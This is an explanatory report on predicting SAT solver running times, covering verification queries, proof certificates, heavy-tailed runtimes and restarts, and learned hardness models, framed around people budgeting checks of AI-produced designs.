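# Predicting how long a solver will take: empirical hardness models, solver portfolios and the checking of AI outputs

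## Satisfiability, solvers and the cost of a check

An empirical hardness model is a learned function that estimates how long a given solver will need on a given problem. A solver is a program that decides problems of one type. The model bases its estimate on measurements that take far less computation than solving the problem. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and Hutter survey more than a decade of their own work on such models. The uses they list include spreading jobs over a cluster of computers and choosing which of several solvers to run.

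The same idea applies to checking AI outputs. Suppose an AI system (the producer) delivers a circuit design or a program, and a person or another system (the overseer) must decide whether to accept it. Some checks finish in seconds, while others run for days and end without a result. An overseer who could tell these apart in advance would know where to spend computing time and which outputs to send back for a simpler version.

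A great many checks translate into one problem, Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a formula over variables that are each true or false. By convention the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is a list of literals (variables or negated variables) of which at least one must be true. The solver has to find an assignment of truth values that makes every clause true, or establish that no such assignment exists. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, use this example with four variables and seven clauses, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

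(a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (a ∨ c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ d)

Four variables allow sixteen assignments. Each clause excludes the two assignments that make all three of its literals false, and no two of these clauses exclude the same assignment, so the seven clauses exclude fourteen. The remaining two assignments have a false and b and d true, with c either true or false, so the formula is satisfiable. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) gives a version with an eighth clause, (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬d), which excludes these two assignments and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

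### From a check to a formula

The simplest example of turning a check into a formula comes from circuit design. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2022) work through a case with two inputs, a and b. The specification is ¬(a ∨ b), which is true only when neither input is true, and the circuit computes ¬a ∧ ¬b. To compare them, an engineer gives both the same inputs and joins their outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which outputs true exactly when its inputs differ. The formula states that this gate outputs true. Any assignment that satisfies it contains an input on which the circuit and the specification disagree. If the formula is unsatisfiable, as it is here, they agree on every input. If the designer had mistakenly used "or" instead of "and", a solver could return a true and b false, an input for which the faulty circuit outputs true but the correct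 output is false.

A check in this form is a verification query, a search whose solutions are flaws. A proof that no solution exists certifies that there are no flaws. Hardware engineers call the circuit version a miter.

The translation into clauses is mechanical. It gives each gate a new variable and a few clauses that relate the variable to the gate's inputs. An "and" gate with inputs p and q and output x becomes (¬x ∨ p) ∧ (¬x ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ x), and all three clauses are true exactly when x equals "p and q". The formula grows in proportion to the circuit, whereas a truth table doubles with each added input, so the table for a circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ rows.

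The meaning of the query's result depends on the encoding, though. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) points out that a faulty encoding can lead to a true theorem about the wrong formula, and argues for proving the encoding correct as well. An overseer who accepts the result "no flaw exists" can therefore conclude only that there is no flaw relative to the specification someone wrote.

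### Evidence for a flaw and evidence for none

Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by substituting its values into the formula and confirming that every clause holds, which takes time proportional to the formula's length. The assignment is a certificate, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate whose length and checking time are bounded by a polynomial in the size of the instance. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently.

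The class coNP contains the problems where every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a form of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Krajíček's *The Cook-Reckhow definition* credits Cook and Reckhow with the theorem that a proof system with polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies (formulas true under every assignment) exists if and only if NP equals coNP. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so the theorem also applies to proofs of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but no one has proved it.

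Many individual formulas can still have short refutations, and the eight-clause example has one. Suppose b and d are both false. Then (¬a ∨ b ∨ d) forces a to be false, (a ∨ c ∨ d) forces c to be true, and (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) has no true literal left. So b ∨ d must hold, and a solver may add it as a new clause. Bryant and colleagues derive b, then d, then ¬a in the same way. The eighth clause contradicts these three, so the proof ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Each step needs only unit propagation, the mechanical forcing of values used above.

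Solvers can write out such proofs as they run, usually in the standard DRAT ("deletion resolution asymmetric tautology") format. A DRAT proof is a sequence of added and deleted clauses. An added clause need not follow from the formula, but it must not make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A separate program checks every addition. The practice arose because, as Bryant and colleagues recall, early developers found bugs in their solvers long after deployment, since a bare "unsatisfiable" gave them nothing to inspect. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs since 2016, and wrong answers there have become rare.

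Checking a DRAT proof takes time polynomial in its length, so checking is slow mainly when the proof is long. Proofs of hundreds of millions of steps are common, according to Bryant and colleagues, and mathematical problems have produced far larger ones. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) tried to divide the numbers from 1 to n into two parts so that neither part contains a triple with a² + b² = c². For n = 7,824 a division exists, and a computer can check it in a second. Proving that none exists for n = 7,825 took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

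The gap was wider still in a related colouring problem. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, asked how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with five colours without giving a, b and a + b the same colour. A solver finds a colouring up to 160 in less than a minute. Proving that no such colouring reaches 161 took over 14 years of processor time, and the proof filled more than two petabytes. Checking the proof took 36 processor years, more than twice as long as finding it.

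However, checking need not take longer than solving. A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that force each step. In the later LRAT format, the proof lists those clauses in order, so the checker does no search, according to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026). Such a checker is small enough for programmers to prove it correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) cites results in which LRAT checking was faster than solving.

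*SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026) shows how much the proof format can matter on a single formula. It describes a search for small algebras that obey the arithmetic laws taught in school but break a further identity. On the largest instance, one well-known solver running on a single thread had no answer after four days. Parallel solvers refuted the formula, but checking one solver's DRAT proof was projected to take more than 50 days. Another parallel solver wrote a proof with hints, which took less time and memory to check than the formula had taken to solve.

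Storing certificates is a separate difficulty. The Pythagorean team published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which others could rebuild the full proof, but the project page's link to the certificate was dead when Szeider looked in August 2026. His tool checks a certificate as a stream while the solver is still running, and he used it on 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem without storing any of them. Anyone who wants to repeat that check has to run the solver again.

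### How solvers search, and when they stop

The oldest complete method is backtracking search. The solver sets one variable to true or false, propagates that choice by working out which other values it forces, and then sets another variable. When a clause becomes false, the solver goes back and tries a different value. On the seven-clause formula above, the solver might start by setting a to true. If b is also true, propagation forces c and then d to be true, which makes (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) false. If b is false, propagation forces d and then c to be true, and the same clause fails. So a must be false, and the search moves to the other half of the tree.

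Clause learning extends this procedure by working out the cause of each dead end and storing it as a new clause. At the first dead end the solver stores ¬a ∨ ¬b, which prevents the same combination from recurring anywhere else in the search. After the second it stores ¬a. Most modern solvers work this way. They can produce proofs with little extra effort because the learned clauses, written down in order, are most of the proof. For the same reason, long searches tend to produce long proofs. The Pythagorean and Schur computations combined clause learning with a look-ahead solver, a second type of backtracking solver that carefully examines the effect of each possible guess. The researchers used the look-ahead solver to split the formula into millions of pieces.

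Local search starts from a full assignment, usually a random one, and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. This can find a solution quickly, but the method is incomplete, meaning it can never prove that no solution exists. On a verification query, a local search solver may therefore find a flaw in the design but cannot show that the design has none.

In practice, every run has a cutoff, a time limit after which the user stops it. Given a verification query, a complete solver therefore finds a flaw, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Running out of time gives no information about whether the design is sound.

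Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024), in *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, indicate roughly how often it occurs. They ran Kissat, a leading clause-learning solver, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 15 gigabytes of memory. Some of their formulas were miters that compare circuits from two hardware verification competitions with optimized versions of the same circuits. Others came from the main track of the SAT competition.

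| Formulas | Number | Answered | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized miters, 2012 circuits | 341 | 336 | 5 |
| Optimized miters, 2020 circuits | 324 | 309 | 15 |
| SAT competition 2022 | 400 | 315 | 85 |
| SAT competition 2023 | 400 | 275 | 125 |

The competition sets are not a fair sample of what an overseer would encounter, because a competition needs formulas that separate good solvers from better ones. The miters are closer to everyday verification work, and fewer than 5 per cent of them went unanswered in each set.

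A solver can also fail on an easy question because it lacks the right technique. Biere and colleagues built more miters that compare a circuit with an exact copy of itself, which a person would recognize as trivially equivalent. With its default settings, Kissat solved all 324 of the miters built from the 2020 circuits. It failed on 28 of them when the team switched off two techniques that detect matching parts. Difficulty therefore depends on both the instance and the solver, so a prediction of running time has to name the solver.

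### Size is a poor guide

All known algorithms for SAT need exponential time in the worst case. But Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that solvers often take only seconds on formulas from hardware and software verification, which typically have hundreds of thousands of variables, while hand-crafted formulas with only hundreds of variables can be too hard for the same solvers. The Schur formula that took 14 processor years has 805 variables, one for each pairing of 161 numbers with five colours. For some crafted families, theorists have proved that every refutation in resolution, the reasoning system underlying most solvers, is exponentially long.

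Researchers studying random formulas found the first good candidate for a measure, other than size, that separates easy instances from hard ones. It is the ratio of clauses to variables, c/v. In a random 3-SAT instance with v variables and c clauses, each clause contains three variables drawn at random, each negated with probability one half. Nearly every formula is satisfiable when c/v is low, because few clauses constrain the variables, and nearly every formula is unsatisfiable when c/v is high.

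A given assignment satisfies one random clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2ᵛ × (7/8)ᶜ. This number falls below one when c/v exceeds about 5.19, and large formulas above that ratio almost never have solutions. The actual crossover from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas comes at a lower ratio, because a minority of formulas with very many solutions raises the average. Experiments in the early 1990s put the crossover at about 4.26. Around that ratio, the share of satisfiable formulas drops steeply from near one to near zero, and the drop is steeper for larger formulas. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

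Running time peaks at the same place. Leyton-Brown and colleagues show this for march_hi, one of the best solvers for random 3-SAT, on formulas with 400 variables and ratios from 3.26 to 5.26. Its mean running time is highest where half the formulas are satisfiable. The pattern had held for every formula size tested, even with the solvers best suited to such formulas. This made c/v the first known feature that predicts difficulty. A feature is any number that can be computed quickly from an instance and used for prediction, and c/v requires only counting clauses and variables. It also helps predict whether a formula is satisfiable. Guessing "satisfiable" below 4.26 and "unsatisfiable" above it was right for 96 per cent of the formulas in that range.

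The same data show that the ratio leaves out much of what determines running time. Among formulas right at the transition, all with 400 variables and nearly the same number of clauses, march_hi's running times differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Part of this variation depends on whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, the solver can stop at the first solution it finds, which may come early or late, but if it isn't, the solver must rule out the whole search tree. Running times therefore varied more among satisfiable formulas, and hard cases were less common among them.

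The threshold is meaningful only for random formulas. After simplification, the satisfiable Pythagorean formula for 7,824 has 14,652 clauses over 3,740 variables, and the unsatisfiable one for 7,825 has 14,672 over 3,745. Both ratios are 3.92, and a random formula of that size and ratio would almost certainly be satisfiable. The ratio does not distinguish the formula for 7,824, which has a solution that anyone can check in a second, from the one for 7,825, which needed a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

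More accurate predictions need more than one feature, and learned models combine dozens. Such predictions have already been used in practice. Heule used a hardness predictor to split the Schur problem into millions of easy pieces, but he had already decided to finish the computation and only needed to organize it. An overseer with a queue of outputs to check and a cutoff needs to know, before running the checks, which ones will end without an answer.

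## Repeated runs on one instance: heavy-tailed running times

A backtracking solver's rule for choosing the next variable often scores several candidates equally, and the solver then breaks the tie by a fixed but arbitrary convention, such as alphabetical order. If it breaks ties at random, it remains complete because it can still search the whole tree, but two runs on the same formula follow different paths and can take very different times. This limits any forecast of running time, because no measurement of the formula can show which path the next run will take.

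Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured how much the runs differ. They added random tie-breaking to three of the fastest solvers of their day. Strong scoring rules leave few exact ties, so they also treated all choices within a set percentage of the best score as tied. They then ran a solver on a single instance, typically 10,000 times with a new random seed each time, and counted the backtracks in each run.

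### Ten thousand runs of one search

One instance came from quasigroup completion, a puzzle similar to sudoku. The solver had to complete an 11-by-11 grid, with 30 per cent of the cells already filled in, so that each of eleven symbols appeared exactly once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 per cent were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetabling formula, 80 per cent of the runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, while 5 per cent had found none after a million. Both instances had solutions and the solvers were complete, so every run would have ended eventually.

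On the quasigroup instance, the average kept jumping as the sample grew, whereas a sample's average normally settles down. The jumps came from occasional runs that were long enough to outweigh most of the earlier ones. The median settled quickly at one backtrack. Researchers had already noticed that average search costs were erratic, and many reported medians for that reason.

Gomes and colleagues explained the wandering average with a power law. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for large x,

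P(X > x) ~ C·x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2,

where X is the length of a run and C is a constant. Under this law, each tenfold increase in x multiplies the chance of a longer run by 10^(−α). If α is 0.5, that factor is about 0.32, so runs a hundred times longer are only ten times rarer. Under a normal distribution the chance collapses much faster, and a value five standard deviations above the mean turns up about three times in ten million. The variance of a heavy-tailed distribution is infinite, and when α is 1 or less the mean is infinite too.

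A coin-toss walk is a simple case with α = 0.5. A walker steps left or right at random until returning to the starting point. Half the walks end after two steps. In a simulation of 10,000 walks, 1 per cent took more than 5,000 steps and about 0.1 per cent took over 200,000.

On a log-log plot, a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α. The solver data gave nearly straight lines over several orders of magnitude. The team then estimated α from roughly the longest 30 per cent of runs, correcting for those they had stopped at a cap, usually a million backtracks.

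| Instance | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Register allocation | 0.102 |
| Quasigroup, order 15, 40% filled | 0.153 |
| School timetabling | 0.219 |
| Quasigroup, order 15, 30% filled | 0.319 |
| Logistics planning, Satz solver | 0.360 |
| Quasigroup, order 30, 55% filled | 0.392 |
| Quasigroup, order 11, 30% filled | 0.466 |
| Logistics planning, Relsat solver | 0.670 |

Every estimate is below 1, which is consistent with an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, as Gomes and colleagues acknowledge, because a complete solver has a finite tree to search. The real distributions are therefore heavy tails truncated at some maximum running time. But that maximum grows exponentially with the size of the instance, and runs on instances of realistic size generally never reach it, so the average of any practical number of runs depends mostly on the few longest.

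### Why starting again helps

A restart stops a run and begins again with a new seed. Suppose that the chance of a run lasting longer than x steps is x^(−0.5), for x of at least 1. The mean is 1 plus the integral of x^(−0.5) from 1 to infinity, which is infinite. Now restart whenever a run reaches 4 steps. Half the runs finish by then, because 4^(−0.5) = 0.5. The expected cost of one attempt is

E[min(X, 4)] = 1 + ∫₁⁴ x^(−0.5) dx = 3,

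and two attempts are needed on average, so the expected total is 3/0.5 = 6 steps. A user who would have waited forever on average now waits six steps.

The cutoff does not need to be chosen precisely in this example. The best value is about 2.9, which gives an expected total of 5.8. A cutoff of 100 gives 21, and even a cutoff of 10,000 gives only about 200. Restarts also remove the heavy tail. With a cutoff of 4, the total can exceed 40 steps only if ten attempts in a row fail, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. A single run without restarts exceeds 40 steps 16 per cent of the time. Gomes and colleagues prove more generally that when attempts are independent and share a fixed cutoff with some chance of success, the probability of exceeding a given total falls geometrically as that total grows.

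One real instance, a larger logistics planning formula, took the original Satz solver 108 minutes but an average of 95 seconds with random restarts. The best cutoff was about 16 backtracks. Fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded within that limit, but a hundred such attempts used only 1,600 backtracks, whereas 70 per cent of uninterrupted runs needed more than 100,000. Restarts therefore benefit from unusually short runs as well as avoiding unusually long ones. The mean number of backtracks was 1,861 with a cutoff of 16, but about 148,000 with a cutoff of 4 and about 308,000 with a cutoff of 128,000. On a block-stacking problem where the team saw no sign of a heavy tail, restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23.

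*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that restarts reduce the expected running time whenever the median is less than half the mean. Half of all attempts finish by the median, so restarting there gives an expected total time of at most twice the median. Restarts make no difference if running times follow an exponential distribution, because a run that has lasted an hour then has the same expected time left as a new one. If all running times within some range are equally likely, restarts increase the expected time.

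Choosing the best cutoff requires knowing the distribution, and a user with a new formula rarely knows it. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) devised a sequence of runs for this case. Their lengths, in units of some short basic run, begin with 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. The solver then repeats these seven runs, adds one of length 8, and continues in the same way. Each time the solver completes a pair of runs of one length, it makes a run of twice that length. The first fifteen runs devote eight units of time to each of the lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sequence divides the time equally among the possible cutoffs, and the number of cutoffs it tries grows only slowly. According to Lorenz, not knowing the distribution increases the running time by a logarithmic factor over the best fixed cutoff. Gomes and colleagues describe the increase as a constant factor, but also report that the sequence often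 converged too slowly in practice.

### Finding a flaw and proving there is none

All the α values in the table come from instances that have a solution. Gomes and colleagues also plotted repeated runs on two quasigroups that cannot be completed. Both curves dropped off sharply, and normal and gamma distributions fitted them best. The team had not found a heavy tail on any unsolvable instance. The likely reason is that a lucky run can stop early only if the instance has a solution, which is also why running times varied more among satisfiable random formulas.

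The difference matters for verification queries. Restarts may find a flaw in a design many times faster, but they help much less if the design is sound, because the solver must then complete a proof. They can even prevent an answer. If every refutation of a formula takes between 900 and 1,100 steps, a solver that discards its work every 500 steps will never finish. An overseer who searches for flaws with many short runs therefore also needs to budget for a long run if they want a certificate that the design is sound.

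The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for heavy tails. It consists of two plotted instances, a lack of counterexamples among the others the team tried, and agreement with earlier work by Frost and colleagues on unsolvable problems. The most detailed later study of when heavy tails appear used only satisfiable instances, so it did not test the asymmetry. The asymmetry is a reasonable working assumption for backtracking solvers, but it has not been proved for every formula.

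### Where the long runs come from

Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few critical variables are responsible for the heavy tails. In a scheduling problem, for example, a handful of tasks may be hard to place, and the rest are easy once those have their slots. A run that happens to place the hard tasks early is short, but one that starts with the easy tasks may place them so that they leave no room for the hard ones. It may then try exponentially many rearrangements of the easy tasks, none of which can help.

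Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) made this idea precise by defining a backdoor as a set of variables for which some choice of values leaves a problem so simple that the solver's own propagation and simplification can finish it in polynomial time. If a formula with thousands of variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver that branched on those 20 first would face at most about a million combinations. *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (Gomes, Fernández and colleagues, 2005) reports that practical instances often have backdoors of only a few dozen variables among thousands. According to *Pareto-like Distributions in Random Binary CSP* (Bessière, Fernández and colleagues, 2003), the theory predicts heavy tails when the backdoor is small enough and the solver's chance of choosing well is low enough. A solver that finds a small backdoor early can finish very quickly, but long runs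 are common because it is unlikely to find one.

The 2005 study also worked out how bad early choices add up to a power law. Its authors ran randomized solvers at least 10,000 times on each of many small random constraint problems, with no cutoff at all, and recorded the dead subtrees that the solver entered. A dead subtree is a part of the search tree that contains no solution, so the solver has to exhaust it before it can get out. On instances with heavy tails, the chance of entering a dead subtree of depth N fell exponentially, in proportion to e^(−bN). The cost of exhausting one grew exponentially, as k^N. A subtree therefore costs more than x steps only if its depth exceeds ln x / ln k, and the chance of such a depth is proportional to

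e^(−b·ln x / ln k) = x^(−b/ln k).

This is a power law with α = b/ln k. The team estimated b and k from the subtrees and compared the resulting α with the value measured directly from the running times. The two values were 0.26 and 0.27 for one instance, and 0.439 and 0.443 for another. The derivation counts only one dead subtree per run, so it gives a lower bound on the tail, but the bound was close to the data in both cases.

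Heavy tails disappeared as the constraints became tighter. In one family of problems, with 17 variables and eight possible values for each, this happened when the constraints ruled out about 9 per cent of the pairs of values. Beyond that point, all runs were long and similar in length. Some of the longest runs on loosely constrained instances exceeded the longest runs on tighter ones, because the solver can prune little of a subtree that contains no solution but has few constraints.

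Better solvers have thinner tails, but their running times are heavy-tailed over a wider range of instances. At one fixed level of constraint, Bessière and colleagues found that α rose from 0.318 to 0.448 when a simple solver began with the most constrained variables instead of choosing at random. In the 2005 study, the heavy-tailed region extended closer to the phase transition as solvers improved.

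These results also explain why some instances found in the 1990s looked exceptionally hard although they lay in the loosely constrained region, where most instances are easy. Later work showed that renaming the variables often made these instances easy to solve, so the difficulty came from an unlucky combination of instance and solver. Anyone who trains a predictor on a single recorded time per instance risks mistaking that bad luck for a property of the instance.

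### Local search and clause learning

Local search solvers behave differently. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail for the local search solver Walksat on a logistics formula where randomized backtracking had one. In *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, Lorenz and Nickerl (2019) ran ProbSAT, another local search solver, 300 times on each of 1,632 satisfiable random formulas. A Weibull distribution, whose mean is always finite, fitted the running times well for about 94 per cent of the formulas. Even with the best cutoff for each formula, restarts would have made the solver only 1.39 times faster on average.

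Running time also depends on which clauses are used to express a formula. Wörz and Lorenz (2021) added random sets of implied clauses to satisfiable formulas, which leaves the set of solutions unchanged. They made 5,000 versions of each formula and averaged 100 local search runs on each version, so most of the remaining spread came from the choice of clauses and little from the seeds. The averages were long-tailed, meaning extreme values were more common than under any exponential distribution, though the mean could still be finite. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) prove that restarts help for every long-tailed distribution. In their setting, a restart would also switch to a new version of the formula.

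It is less clear whether these results apply to clause-learning solvers. Relsat, one of the solvers in the 2000 experiments, learned clauses in a limited way. Its tail on the logistics formula was thinner than that of Satz, which did not learn clauses (α of 0.670 against 0.360), but it was still heavy. In the 2005 study, it is only a conjecture that the pattern also holds for solvers with clause learning.

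Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, tested Glucose, a leading clause-learning solver, on 53 instances from the 2020 SAT competition. For each instance, they recorded every clause that Glucose learned while solving it. They then added a random 1 per cent of these clauses to the original formula and ran Glucose again from the beginning, 5,000 times per instance with a new random selection each time. On 21 of the 53 instances, Glucose took longer on average with the added clauses, even though they gave it part of its earlier work. It had solved each original formula within 95 minutes, but some of the extended versions took more than ten days.

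The running times had several peaks, and mixtures of Weibull distributions with long tails described them well. Such mixtures have finite means, so they are milder than the power laws of 2000. The variation also came from changing the added clauses, and changing only the random seed might produce less. The results show that clause-learning solvers can have extreme runs on logically equivalent formulas of nearly the same size, but they do not establish a power law for repeated runs on a single formula. The slowdowns were more frequent on satisfiable instances (12 of 19) than on unsatisfiable ones (9 of 34). This fits the asymmetry between finding solutions and proving that none exist, but it concerns average times and not the shape of the tails.

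A clause-learning solver that restarts drops its current partial assignment but keeps the clauses it has learned, so successive attempts are not independent and the geometric argument above no longer applies directly. Frequent restarts need not prevent a proof of unsatisfiability, because the learned clauses preserve the solver's progress.

### Forecasting a distribution

Even a perfect model cannot predict the length of a single randomized run exactly. Researchers commonly measure prediction error on the base-10 logarithm of running time, where an error of 1.0 means being wrong by a factor of ten. In the earlier example, where the chance of exceeding x steps is x^(−0.5), a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly and made the best single guess would still have a root mean squared error of 0.87, or a factor of about seven. For an exponential distribution, the error would be 0.56, or a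 factor of about 3.6. More features or training data cannot reduce these errors, because the errors come from the solver's random choices.

A forecast can instead describe the whole distribution. In the example, it would give a run a 90 per cent chance of finishing within 100 steps and a 99 per cent chance of finishing within 10,000. This is more useful to an overseer with a fixed cutoff than an estimate of the mean, which does not exist in this case.

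Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) built a predictor of this kind, called DistNet, in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions*. They ran five solvers, four for SAT and one for planning, 100 times on each of thousands of instances. For each of seven sets of instances, they looked for the standard family of distributions that best fitted the running times, which was usually the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the time is normally distributed). They then trained a small neural network to predict the parameters of an instance's distribution from the instance's features, adjusting the network to make the observed running times as probable as possible.

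On four of the seven sets, DistNet's predictions for unseen instances came close to the fit from 100 solver runs on the instance itself. Earlier methods first fitted a distribution to each training instance, which requires many runs per instance. DistNet learns from individual runs, and on one large set it did better with 16 runs per instance than a competing method with 100. It was weaker on the smallest set, 2,000 factoring formulas for the clause-learning solver Clasp, where it fitted the training instances noticeably better than new ones.

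A solver can also use predicted running-time distributions to decide when to restart. Lorenz and Nickerl trained a similar system for their local search solver and made it 1.06 times faster overall and more than 1.21 times faster on hard instances. The gain is modest, but even ideal restart times would have made the solver only 1.39 times faster.

DistNet's results provide little evidence about the most extreme runs. Eggensperger and colleagues kept only instances that the solver always finished within the cutoff, so a single timeout in 100 runs was enough to exclude an instance. Their candidate distributions also did not include a power law. Clasp's running times had short tails in their data, but the filter would have removed many instances with heavy tails. An overseer most needs to identify these excluded instances, because a check on one of them may finish quickly in one run and reach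 the cutoff without an answer in another.

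## How a runtime predictor is built

In 2002, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham proposed the standard method for predicting running time, using a problem from auction theory. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and the auctioneer has to find the set of bids that brings in the most money without selling anything twice, which is NP-hard. Researchers in parallel computing and planning had been fitting simple forecasts of running time since the 1990s, but these three researchers tried several kinds of regression on many features of each instance.

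The group then turned to SAT. For *Understanding Random SAT* (2004), Nudelman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues generated 20,000 random 3-SAT formulas, each with 400 variables and a clause-to-variable ratio between 3.26 and 5.26. They computed 91 features of each formula and ran three solvers on all of them without a cutoff. A second set of 20,000 formulas, all at the critical ratio of 4.26, took about four months of processor time, compared with one month for the first set.

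The procedure is the same for any problem. A researcher picks a distribution of instances and one or more solvers, computes features of every instance, records how long each solver takes, and fits a function from features to running time. The researcher then tests the function on instances not used in the fitting, because a flexible function can reproduce its training data and still predict poorly on new instances. Nudelman and colleagues fitted their models on 70 per cent of the formulas, adjusted settings on 15 per cent and tested on the rest.

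The resulting model describes one solver on one distribution of instances. Changing the solver means collecting new running times, and the model may be useless on a different distribution.

### What to measure

Guessing which features will matter is hard, so Leyton-Brown and colleagues recommend including every plausible one and letting the fitting procedure discard the unhelpful ones. They require only that a program can compute each feature in low-order polynomial time. By 2012 their list for SAT had grown to 138 features. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012) describes them all and groups most of them by how long they take to compute.

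| Group | Features | Cost class |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | 7 | Trivial or cheap |
| Graph statistics | 29 | Mostly expensive |
| Balance of literals and clause lengths | 13 | Cheap or expensive |
| Closeness to Horn form | 6 | Expensive |
| Linear-programming relaxation | 6 | Moderate |
| Tree-search probes | 7 | Cheap or expensive |
| Local search probes | 22 | Cheap |
| Clause-learning probes | 18 | Cheap |
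| Survey propagation | 18 | Moderate |
| Time taken to compute the other features | 12 | No extra cost |

The seven-clause formula from the start of this report illustrates the simpler groups. Its ratio of clauses to variables is 1.75. The variable c appears three times plain and three times negated, and each of the others has a three-to-two split, so the formula is well balanced. In an unbalanced formula, most variables appear mainly with one sign, and a solver can satisfy many clauses by giving each variable the value that matches its more common sign.

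A Horn clause has at most one unnegated literal, and three of the seven clauses are Horn. Unit propagation alone decides any formula made up entirely of Horn clauses, which is a reason to expect less search when nearly all the clauses are Horn.

The graph statistics describe how the constraints connect. One graph joins each variable to the clauses that contain it, another joins variables that share a clause, and a third joins clauses in which some variable appears with opposite signs. For each graph, the program records summary figures such as the mean, minimum and maximum number of neighbours per node. It also measures path lengths in the variable graph and how tightly neighbouring clauses are linked in the clause graph. A solver may be able to handle loosely connected parts of a formula almost separately. The seven-clause formula has no such parts, because every variable shares a clause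 with every other.

The linear-programming relaxation lets each variable take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 (false) or 1 (true). A negated variable ¬x counts as 1 − x, and the literals in each clause must add up to at least 1. Efficient algorithms can solve this problem, and any solution containing only zeros and ones satisfies the original formula. The features measure how far the solution's values are from whole numbers.

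Suppose x, y and z must all differ. The clauses (x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ ¬y) make x and y differ, and similar clauses cover the other two pairs. The relaxation requires x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1, and its only solution sets all three variables to 0.5, as far from whole numbers as possible. The formula is unsatisfiable because three variables cannot all differ when there are only two truth values.

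Survey propagation is a probabilistic inference method that estimates how likely each variable is to be true in every solution, false in every solution, or free to take either value. Estimates close to certainty may help a solver make good early choices.

Probing features come from running a solver briefly and recording its behaviour. Two local search programs and a clause-learning solver run for two seconds each. The features include how many flips the local search programs make before they stop improving, and the number and lengths of the clauses the other solver learns. Probes of one type of solver often help to predict the runtime of another. Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that, on random formulas, the average quality of the assignments reached by short local searches was among the most useful features for predicting a tree-search solver's runtime.

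Computing a formula's features can take longer than solving it. For a set of software verification formulas, Hutter and colleagues needed an average of 59 seconds per formula to compute all the features and 4.9 seconds to compute just the trivial and quick ones, while the solver MiniSat took an average of 0.89 seconds to solve each formula. On industrial competition formulas, computing all the features took 231 seconds, compared with an average MiniSat run of 1,146 seconds. In the worst industrial case, computing the features took about 6,000 seconds, longer than the solver's one-hour cutoff.

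Leaving out the features that are slow to compute made no statistically significant difference to accuracy on any of the SAT sets. An overseer with a queue of quick checks would still do better to run each check for a few seconds first and compute features only for those that haven't finished.

### Estimating the size of a search tree

Knuth showed in the 1970s how to estimate the size of a search tree without exploring all of it. A probe starts at the root and picks a branch at random at each fork until it reaches a dead end. If the tree has two branches at every fork and the probe stops after k forks, the estimate is 2ᵏ dead ends, the number a tree of uniform depth k would have.

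Take a small tree with four dead ends, one after one fork, one after two and two after three. Half of all probes stop after one fork and give an estimate of 2. A quarter stop after two and give 4, and the remaining quarter stop after three and give 8. The average is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 4,

which is the correct number. This works for any finite tree, because a probe reaches a dead end at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and multiplying by the estimate of 2ᵏ makes each dead end count exactly once.

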